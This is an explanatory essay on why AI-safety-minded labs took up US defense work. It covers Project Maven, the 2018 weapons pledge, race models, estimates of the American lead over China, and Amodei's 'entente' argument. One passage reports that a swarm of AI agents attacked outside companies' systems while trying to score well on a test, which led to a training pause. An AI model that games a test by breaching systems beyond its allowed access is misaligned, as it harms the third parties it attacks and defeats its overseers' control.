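# National security arguments for defense work in the AI safety community

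## Background: from refusing military work to seeking it

From 2024 onward, several companies whose founders or staff worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe began supplying AI to the US military and intelligence agencies. Their executives, and some former researchers, defended this on grounds of both national security and safety. They argued that careful companies in democratic countries ought to lead in AI, and that a careful supplier could influence how the military used it. In 2018, much of the field had leaned against military work. Google's employees pressured the company into leaving a Pentagon drone program, and Google published a list of weapons and surveillance work it would not do. The same year, the founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought, signed a pledge against weapons that kill without a human decision.

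### The AI safety community and its objections

The AI safety community is a loose group of researchers, funders, laboratory staff and online forums focused mainly on severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Some members worry mostly about systems that pursue goals their developers never intended, others about people who would use AI to build weapons or seize power. The community includes nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, and donors such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Most of the people who protested against military work in 2018 came from the wider technology workforce, which overlaps with the safety community but is much larger.

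Many members of the AI safety community work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). One reason is that these companies have the newest models and the computing power to study them. Another is the strategic argument that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI anyway, it is better for cautious people to build it, or at least to be present when a company decides how to train and release it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 on roughly this reasoning. Good salaries and interesting problems presumably matter too, though it is hard to say how much. Someone who has accepted the strategic argument for building AI is already partway to accepting it for military work.

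Even so, defense work troubled many of them, most obviously because it can involve killing. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) held that the decision to take a human life should never be left to a machine, partly because there might be no person to hold responsible for the death. Many people with no interest in AI safety share this objection. It also has little to do with safety research in the narrow sense, since a targeting system that hits what its operators meant to hit has not malfunctioned. A researcher could be very worried about humanity losing control of AI and still not object to an army using a system that works as intended.

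The worry about arms races is closer to the community's main concern. In a 2015 open letter, the Future of Life Institute called starting a military AI arms race a bad idea and asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Two militaries that each fear falling behind have reason to cut testing short and to hand decisions to machines because people are slower. The pledge's signers added that one group acting alone could set off such a race, and that the world had neither the technical tools nor the institutions to manage it.

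Members also feared what AI would do to the distribution of power. A government that wants to use force against its own population normally needs soldiers, police and officials who will cooperate, and autonomous weapons reduce that need. The signers wrote that such weapons make killing less risky, less difficult and harder to attribute, so they could become instruments of oppression, especially when connected to surveillance data. In remarks published by Gizmodo, Tallinn warned of nearly the reverse, that the existing military powers might end up handing their power to non-state actors and fringe groups. These fears conflict, because the threat from fringe groups is a reason to keep the technology with a few responsible states, which might themselves use it for oppression.

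Reliability is another objection. Campaigners for a ban said that autonomous weapons would be hard to control, easier to hack and likely to reach the black market, as the Future of Life Institute's Conn reported in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018). *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran the Pentagon's drone program in 2018, wrote in February 2026 that nobody should consider any current large language model for a fully autonomous weapon. Shanahan's objection would weaken as models improved. Better models would not weaken the objections about killing, arms races and power, and might well strengthen the last two.

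### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 as its first major effort to bring in technology companies to put AI to military use. The Pentagon's 1,100 drones produced far more footage than analysts could easily use. Maven's contractors were to supply software that would pick out vehicles and other objects in the footage, to help the military aim its bombing of the Islamic State. Google won a contract that September through an intermediary, ECS Federal. Google's executives played the deal down as worth $9 million, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2018).

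Many Google employees learned of the work only in late February 2018, and the press reported it in March. In early April, some 3,000 of them signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, which Global News printed in full in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures, and by May the total was close to 4,000.

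The letter rejected two defenses of the work that people made again after 2024. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers answered that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, and that the military could easily use the software for those same purposes once it had it. They also rejected the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too. Much of the rest of the letter concerned Google's brand, its users' trust, and its ability to hire. The signers mentioned fears of biased and weaponized AI, but they made no argument based on catastrophic risk.

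About a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo (2018) spoke to several of them and found that their reasons varied. Some thought that humans, not algorithms, should do work this close to killing, and some thought that Google should stay out of military work altogether. Others had lost faith in executives because they felt that executives no longer listened to staff, or disliked unrelated decisions such as Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference. Google replied that the software flagged images for a human to review and was meant to save lives. It also claimed to be supplying only open-source software, which the Pentagon could have used without Google's help. If that was right, a refusal would have denied the military only the help of Google's engineers.

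The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against robotic weapons, also supported the protest. It published a letter urging Google to withdraw, and more than 700 academics signed it. The safety community was linked to the protest partly through the Future of Life Institute, which publicized the letter in *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military*.

On June 1, 2018, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. This was a limited win for the employees, since Google did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts. Senior defense officials criticized the company for failing to support national security while it continued to work in China, and Bloomberg's reporters judge that Google's withdrawal set back the Pentagon's efforts to develop military AI. Maven continued, and Palantir, a data analysis company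 with many military customers, took on much of the work. Palantir's Maven system later included Claude, Anthropic's AI model, until the Pentagon removed the model in 2026. One company's refusal therefore appears to have delayed the program without stopping it, and both sides of the later debate can cite this as evidence.

### Google's principles and the weapons pledge

Google published its AI principles on June 7, 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, tied them directly to the months of argument over Maven. Most of the document is a list of general aims such as avoiding unfair bias. The part that mattered for defense was a section on applications that Google would not pursue, which had four entries:

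- technologies likely to cause overall harm, with an exception where Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to help directly in injuring them;
- surveillance tools that break internationally accepted norms;
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with widely accepted principles of human rights and international law.

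Google added that it would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Google's principles fell well short of what the employees had asked for, which was no warfare technology of any kind. Google excluded technologies based on their main purpose, and Maven might have passed that test, since software that labels objects in video has many purposes. A general language model would be even harder to exclude. The principles did have some effect at first. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding on a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required certifications.

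In July, Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, announced the weapons pledge at a large AI research conference in Stockholm. The safety community organized this effort, after at most sympathizing with the one at Google. The signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" efforts to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and called on governments to regulate them. Conn defined these as weapons that identify, target and kill a person with no human making the final decision. The definition excluded the drones then in use, which people controlled, and systems that only defend against other weapons.

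More than 160 organizations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge by the time it was announced, and it has since passed 5,200 signatures. Google DeepMind signed as an organization. WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* named its three co-founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, as individual signatories. Australian Defence Magazine also listed Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research, and the academics Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Elon Musk signed too. Neither his AI company xAI, founded five years later, nor Anthropic existed at the time.

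The pledge was firmer than Google's principles in that it made no exception for cases where the benefits seemed large enough, but it was also much narrower. A signer could help with intelligence analysis, or with software that proposed targets for an officer to approve, without violating its wording. It is harder to say what "support" covers when a company sells a general model and does not control how the buyer uses it. Nobody had much reason to settle that in 2018, when the military AI in dispute was software built for a particular job. The signers also had no way to enforce the pledge on one another.

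People were already talking about a contest with other powers. The Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body that included Google's former chairman Eric Schmidt, had compared the importance of winning the global race to adopt AI to that of nuclear weapons in the 1940s. China was among the 26 countries that had by then backed some kind of ban on autonomous weapons, although its diplomats meant a ban on their use, not their development.

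### The turn toward defense work

The frontier labs changed course over about two years.

| Date | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy |
| November 2024 | Anthropic | Began offering Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies with Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of military drones and other weapons, on defense against drones |
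| February 2025 | Google | Published new AI principles without the explicit exclusions for weapons and surveillance |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude |
| April 2026 | Google | Agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose |

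The product had changed along with the policies. Maven was software for one task. Under the July 2025 contracts, the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, after obtaining more than 400 pages of records through a lawsuit. Because a general model isn't built for one task, limits on its use have to come from the contract, the company's policy or the model's own safeguards.

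The Pentagon began to insist on an all-lawful-use clause in contracts, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted terms of this kind (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Anthropic held out for limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, which can bar a company from defense contracts. Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's action. A federal judge struck down the blacklisting in August 2026 (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), but an appeals court hearing a separate challenge upheld the designation in September (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

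People who favor defense work by safety-minded companies have relied on five main arguments:

- A developer that is well ahead of its rivals has time to spend on caution, so an American lead over China makes AI safer.
- Powerful AI will bring military power with it, so democracies should arm themselves with it before autocracies do.
- Much of what defense agencies want, such as intelligence analysis, cyber defense and logistics, is harmless enough for a company that would never build a weapon.
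- A safety-minded company or employee can shape military use better by taking part than by refusing.
- Elected governments, and not private companies, should decide how a democracy's armed forces use AI.

Most advocates rely on more than one of these arguments, though some are hard to combine. A company that takes defense work to shape how the military uses AI will eventually want to forbid a use that the government considers lawful. It must then choose between trying to shape that use and deferring to the government.

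## Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead over China buys time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a widely read version of the argument that an American lead makes AI safer. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, according to a course page from Aalborg University. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what a skilled person can do, might well arrive by 2027. He expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human expert, soon afterward. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted his roots in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that overlaps heavily with the AI safety community.

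He also founded an investment fund of the same name that bets on the growth of AI. Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* that it managed $1.5 billion by October 2025. The fund nearly collapsed in July 2026 after making AI bets with borrowed money. It lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026). The fund also held a stake in Anthropic. Aschenbrenner therefore stands to profit from a large AI boom, which is a reason to treat his forecasts with some care. This financial interest matters less for his reasoning about safety, which readers can check step by step.

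### How national power becomes a condition of safety

In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", Aschenbrenner reasons roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage to whoever has it first.
2. China can compete for it if the Chinese government makes a serious effort.
3. Building superintelligence safely may require a developer to slow down for months at a critical moment.
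4. Developers in a close race will not slow down, and a treaty would not hold them back.
5. So only an alliance of democracies with a long lead will be able to slow down when it matters.

Aschenbrenner's main example of military advantage is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, it lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that superintelligent systems might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in AI could matter as much.

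The comparison is weaker than the figures make it look. The coalition fought with weapons it had already built and trained people to use, whereas a country with a lead in AI research would still have to turn that lead into equipment. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find hidden submarines, sabotage missiles with tiny drones and build interceptors in huge numbers, so that a nuclear arsenal would no longer protect its owner. Much of his argument depends on this speculation.

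Aschenbrenner considered China a serious competitor, even though its best models were then second-tier, because he expected it to build more computing capacity than the United States and steal the algorithms. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometer chips, which he considered good enough for AI, though the same performance would cost two to three times as much. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centers more than chips would, and China had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States had in total. He thought American laboratories had better algorithms but guarded them so poorly that China would obtain the key ones within 12 to 24 months. He mostly assumed that the Chinese government wanted to race.

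Aschenbrenner argues against a treaty by comparing AI with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their arsenals but kept thousands of weapons each, so neither could gain much by cheating. An agreement to keep almost none would have been far less stable, because a small secret program could overturn the balance. He thinks AI resembles the unstable case. If a few months of progress can be decisive, a government that secretly restarts its program gains an enormous advantage, and every government knows this.

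Aschenbrenner therefore relies on the lead itself for safety. He imagines a developer in the middle of an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems rapidly improve their successors, delaying by six months to check that it can trust the new systems, or moving much of its computing power to safety research. He thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for either, but a developer with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it and still finish first. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

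If Aschenbrenner is right, people worried about AI have a safety reason to support anything that lengthens the American lead, such as data centers, chip export controls or better protection against spies, even though competition with another country is normally a reason to expect less caution. He concludes that American labs "have a duty to work with the intelligence community and the military". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later made a related case for a coalition of democracies, which he called an entente.

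Aschenbrenner needs more argument to get from the value of an American lead to a duty to do defense work. An intelligence agency does not speed up AI research by using a model to summarize documents, and Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million would pay for very little of the $100 billion computing clusters he was expecting. Enforcement is a better link between the lead and defense work. He wants the United States to use its lead to impose safety norms on other countries, backed by American military power, and the military would need the technology to do that. Labs might also need the government's help to keep out foreign spies. Still, someone could agree that American companies should stay ahead but doubt that military contracts help much.

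### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had modeled the problem mathematically more than a decade earlier in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

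Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

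Suppose an American team has a capability of 0.7 and a Chinese team 0.5, each knows both numbers, and enmity is 1. If the American team chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.2. The Chinese team can beat that with a safety level just below 0.3, and it will, because a risky win is worth about 0.3 to it and a loss is worth nothing. The American team then has to cut its own precautions. The undercutting ends only when American safety has fallen to 0.2, because the Chinese team can then do no better than tie, even with no precautions. The American team wins, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

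If enmity is instead 0.5, the American team can keep its safety level at 0.4. To win, the Chinese team would have to lower its own below 0.2, and winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. Losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to go that low. The chance of disaster falls to 60%, although neither team has become more capable.

In general, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

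| Gap between the teams | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

This supports Aschenbrenner's central point, since a larger gap means a safer winner. But it also gives enmity as much weight as the lead, so a national effort that doubled the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 would not make the winner any safer if it also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1. In this example, the follower's enmity sets the leader's safety level, because the follower decides whether a risky win is better than a loss. So if the United States is ahead, the relevant enmity is how bad an American victory looks to Beijing. Aschenbrenner writes at length about how bad a Chinese victory would be for Americans. His proposed deal would presumably reduce China's enmity, but he would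 offer it only once the race was nearly over.

The number of teams also affects the risk. If the maximum capability is 1, enmity is 1 and everyone's capability is public, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Information can also raise the risk. If neither of two teams knew its own capability or its rival's, the risk would fall to 50%, because neither could tell exactly how far it had to cut safety to win. But Armstrong and his coauthors point out that secrecy might make trust harder to build.

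The units in the model are arbitrary, so nobody can convert a lead of three months into a gap of 0.2. The teams also move only once and cannot steal from each other. A more serious limit for testing Aschenbrenner's argument is that the leading team uses its whole advantage for precautions because the model gives it no other option. A real company can use its lead to win customers or to build its next AI model sooner.

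### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) challenged the argument using two assumptions that they thought any case for racing required. They accepted, without defending, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and care above all about their own survival. If both are true, they argued, a race is far too dangerous to enter.

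China would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded, since success would leave China defenseless. It could limit the attack to cyber weapons or conventional missiles aimed at data centers and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman considered three ways the United States might avoid an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States might hide the project, which seems unlikely given the energy, chips and people involved. Or China might hold off because it thought it had a good chance of winning, but the race would then have to be very close, leaving the United States no lead to use for safety.

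Espionage leads to a similar problem. The lead disappears if China can steal American research, but China is more tempted to attack if it can't.

Katzke and Futerman argued that a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in AI capability, because if AI improved gradually, other states would see the danger coming and could match the system, steal it or interfere. But a sudden jump leaves the least time to develop ways of keeping control of the system. They also argued that whoever controlled such a system could overpower the rest of their own country, and so might end the democracy that the victory was meant to protect.

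They then asked whether governments are stuck racing anyway. In a prisoner's dilemma they would be, since each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman thought the situation was closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. They illustrated it with these payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
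|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine. That threshold is low, but it depends on numbers chosen to illustrate the idea. If racing while China held back were worth 12 instead of 2, the United States would race whatever it expected China to do, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore largely about what happens to a country that wins. He thinks a winner with a two-year lead could probably manage the dangers, while Katzke and Futerman think it would first have to survive a war, a loss of control and a concentration of power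 at home.

Katzke and Futerman also gave an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that considers both outcomes equally terrible will build it. An agreement with reliable inspections could lower the 20% chance, which is why they put so much weight on verification. They expected that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI. That looks harder now, because the companies with Pentagon contracts also sell general models to the public.

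Aschenbrenner had conceded part of this. He wrote that the incentives for a first strike would be tremendous, at least initially, and he wanted to offer China a deal partly to prevent a last-minute attack. He and his critics disagree about how China would react on learning that it was certain to lose. He expects it to negotiate, while they think it might attack. Neither side has much evidence, and the use of nuclear weapons in 1945 is a poor guide because Japan had no similar weapon to fire back.

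A supporter of defense work can avoid much of the critique by claiming only that AI gives armies large but gradual advantages, as other technologies have. On that view, China has less reason to attack, and falling behind for a while is not fatal. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can try to keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, and supplying today's models to the military fits that description. But the weaker claim also makes a lead of a few months, and the supposed duty to protect it, much less important.

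### How long the lead is

Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of about two years over China. The estimates from 2026 are all much shorter, but most of them measure a slightly different gap, between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which companies offer only as a service. The best open-weight models in late 2026 come from China.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew because Moonshot released nothing better in the meantime. DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, was 130 days behind on the same index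 at its release. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a leading Chinese model had matched GPT-4 more than a year after OpenAI released it. These figures are not fully comparable, but they suggest that the public lead shrank.

Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models overall lagged by an average of four months in early 2026. In October it estimated a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which matter more for military power than most test scores do. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to tests whose questions they have seen. If so, public scores understate how far behind Chinese models are.

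All of these figures leave out unreleased models. American labs have stronger models in private than in public, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. The real American lead could therefore be longer, although Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Amodei, who can see Anthropic's unreleased models, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

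If the lead were three months and China kept its usual pace, the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner imagined would leave the United States three months behind. By Amodei's estimate, the pause would use up between half of the lead and all of it. Only a lead close to two years would leave the margin Aschenbrenner considered healthy. The pause might shrink the lead by less if Chinese companies depend partly on copying American models, because they would then have less to copy. Even so, by any of these measures, the lead in 2026 was shorter than he thought safety required.

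This may be partly because governments did not do what he hoped. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He had called for tight security and praised export controls on chips, but the United States later loosened those controls.

### Whether anyone spends the lead

Until 2026 there was little sign of a leading company deliberately giving up part of its advantage for safety. Amodei had thought that earlier proposals to slow down made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He changed his position in September 2026, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that developers needed time to catch up on safety. He also cited an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked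 outside companies' systems while trying to score well on a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

In November, Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei announced the delay in a follow-up essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which he said that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

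The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay was worth much less than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in the group's model, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later, and thought this was a slight underestimate. Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so its staff could keep improving their methods. The group thought another of Anthropic's measures would matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The group estimated that continuing this throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

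If the forecasters are right, the delay gained very little time and used up very little of the lead. Its value then depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Better protection for the weights would make the lead harder to steal, which Aschenbrenner would count as progress. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of a lead for alignment work. Another wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and was using its computers for later stages, as it would have done anyway, and outsiders have no good way to check this.

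Amodei's remark about American companies raises a problem that Aschenbrenner mostly skips. He treats the lead as something the United States owns and can choose to use up. In practice several companies share it, and one that slows down will lose ground to its American competitors well before it loses any to China. A company many months ahead of China can therefore feel it has only weeks to spare. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over the leading labs, which would have removed this problem. Amodei instead proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

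Using the lead to slow down for safety faces political resistance. Leavy (2026) states the objection in his title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The same fear of China that persuades people to build a lead makes it hard to persuade them to use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei's reply that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

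How much a lead helps depends on how long the safety work will take. In September, Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His range for the American lead goes up to only one year, and he was counting on coordination to provide the extra time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

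## Amodei's argument for arming democracies with AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a lead over China mainly so that democracies can defend themselves, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted one mainly so that developers could slow down. Amodei fears that a government with powerful AI could make a dictatorship permanent and overpower other countries, and he thinks only AI of similar strength can stop such a government. By powerful AI he means models that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. He made the argument in three essays between October 2024 and June 2026, becoming more explicit over time about both military uses and the limits he wanted on them.

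### The entente

Amodei devoted most of *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) to what AI could do for health, poverty and science, but he was less confident about politics. In a passage that Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #86* (2024), he wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy and peace. He argued that AI can help either side in a conflict, and that better surveillance and propaganda are especially useful to a dictator. He thought people who wanted AI to support democracy would have to fight for that outcome.

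Amodei proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, build larger models quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share in AI's benefits (the "carrot") to any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off giving up the contest and taking the same offer.

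Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, credits the name "entente" to both Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. Not all RAND researchers favor such a strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster as advanced AI develops, whatever course the technology takes. Their plan explicitly does not aim to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it.

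Amodei hoped the entente might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival. In extracts that North (2025) published, he added that democracies might turn their AI superiority into a durable advantage. They could also use AI to get uncensored information to people in closed countries, which he thought had a good chance of undermining authoritarian rule.

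Amodei's plan is milder than some related proposals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) discusses it alongside the idea that the first country to build superintelligence could forcibly shut down every other country's AI programs. Amodei's coalition would instead stay ahead and use its lead to press other countries diplomatically. But this pressure works only if the coalition is strong enough to make resistance hopeless.

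Amodei compared the offer of benefits to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology. The comparison also points to a risk, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada and the United States had helped it build for peaceful purposes. AI may be easier to share safely in one respect, because a company can sell access to a model in its own data center and later cut the customer off. But a country that can download a Chinese model only months behind the best American ones has less to fear from being cut off. The threat of exclusion would be stronger if the gap grew, or if running the models required chips that only the coalition could supply.

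When the essay appeared, Mowshowitz asked how the plan's targets would respond when they learned of it. The plan is weak on this point. Aschenbrenner would at least have offered not to interfere in China's affairs, whereas Amodei's coalition would ask its members to support promoting democracy. The Chinese Communist Party could easily see that as a request to help end its own rule. In the race model of Armstrong and his coauthors, that kind of fear makes both sides less careful.

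### How defense work became part of the safety mission

The entente gave armies an important role. Amodei explicitly linked this to Anthropic's own business in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and listed five things a national security adviser should worry about. The geniuses might have hostile goals of their own, terrorists might use them, or a government or company might use them to seize power. They might also disrupt the economy, or change the world so fast that other things went wrong.

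Amodei counts a government's seizure of power as a risk from AI, just like a model escaping human control. Anthropic exists to reduce the risks of AI, so by his reasoning its work includes keeping dictators from gaining the advantage. A researcher who thinks AI safety means only keeping models under control could agree with everything Amodei believes about China and still see defense contracts as separate from safety.

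Amodei worries about four tools in particular: fully autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, AI propaganda, and AI that advises leaders on strategy, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck". Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. The signers of the 2018 weapons pledge had made a similar point about armed robots, and Amodei extends it to the police, informers and propagandists that a dictatorship also needs.

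Amodei ranks the actors he fears, beginning with the Chinese Communist Party. China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government, and already uses AI surveillance, including in its repression of the Uyghurs. Democracies that are competitive in AI are second on his list, because a small group in government could use AI tools to get around the usual safeguards. He puts other autocracies with large data centers third, since their governments could seize the computers in them, and AI companies fourth.

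Amodei considers whether the danger might be smaller because nuclear weapons could deter a country from conquering others with AI. He isn't confident of this, because powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda without a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense.

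The other reason for hope is that people might develop defenses, such as drones to fight drones. Amodei thinks these would work only if the defender had comparably powerful AI. He fears that the leader in AI may pull further ahead until nobody can catch up, because each generation of AI can help design the next. He wants to be sure that no authoritarian country reaches that stage first.

Put together, the argument for defense work runs roughly like this:

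1. Powerful AI could let a dictatorship control its own people indefinitely and overpower other countries.
2. Only comparably powerful AI can defend against that.
3. The country in the lead may become impossible to catch.
4. Democracies therefore need to have the best AI.
5. It will protect them only if their armed forces and intelligence agencies can use it.
6. So a company that wants to prevent AI-enabled tyranny should supply those agencies.

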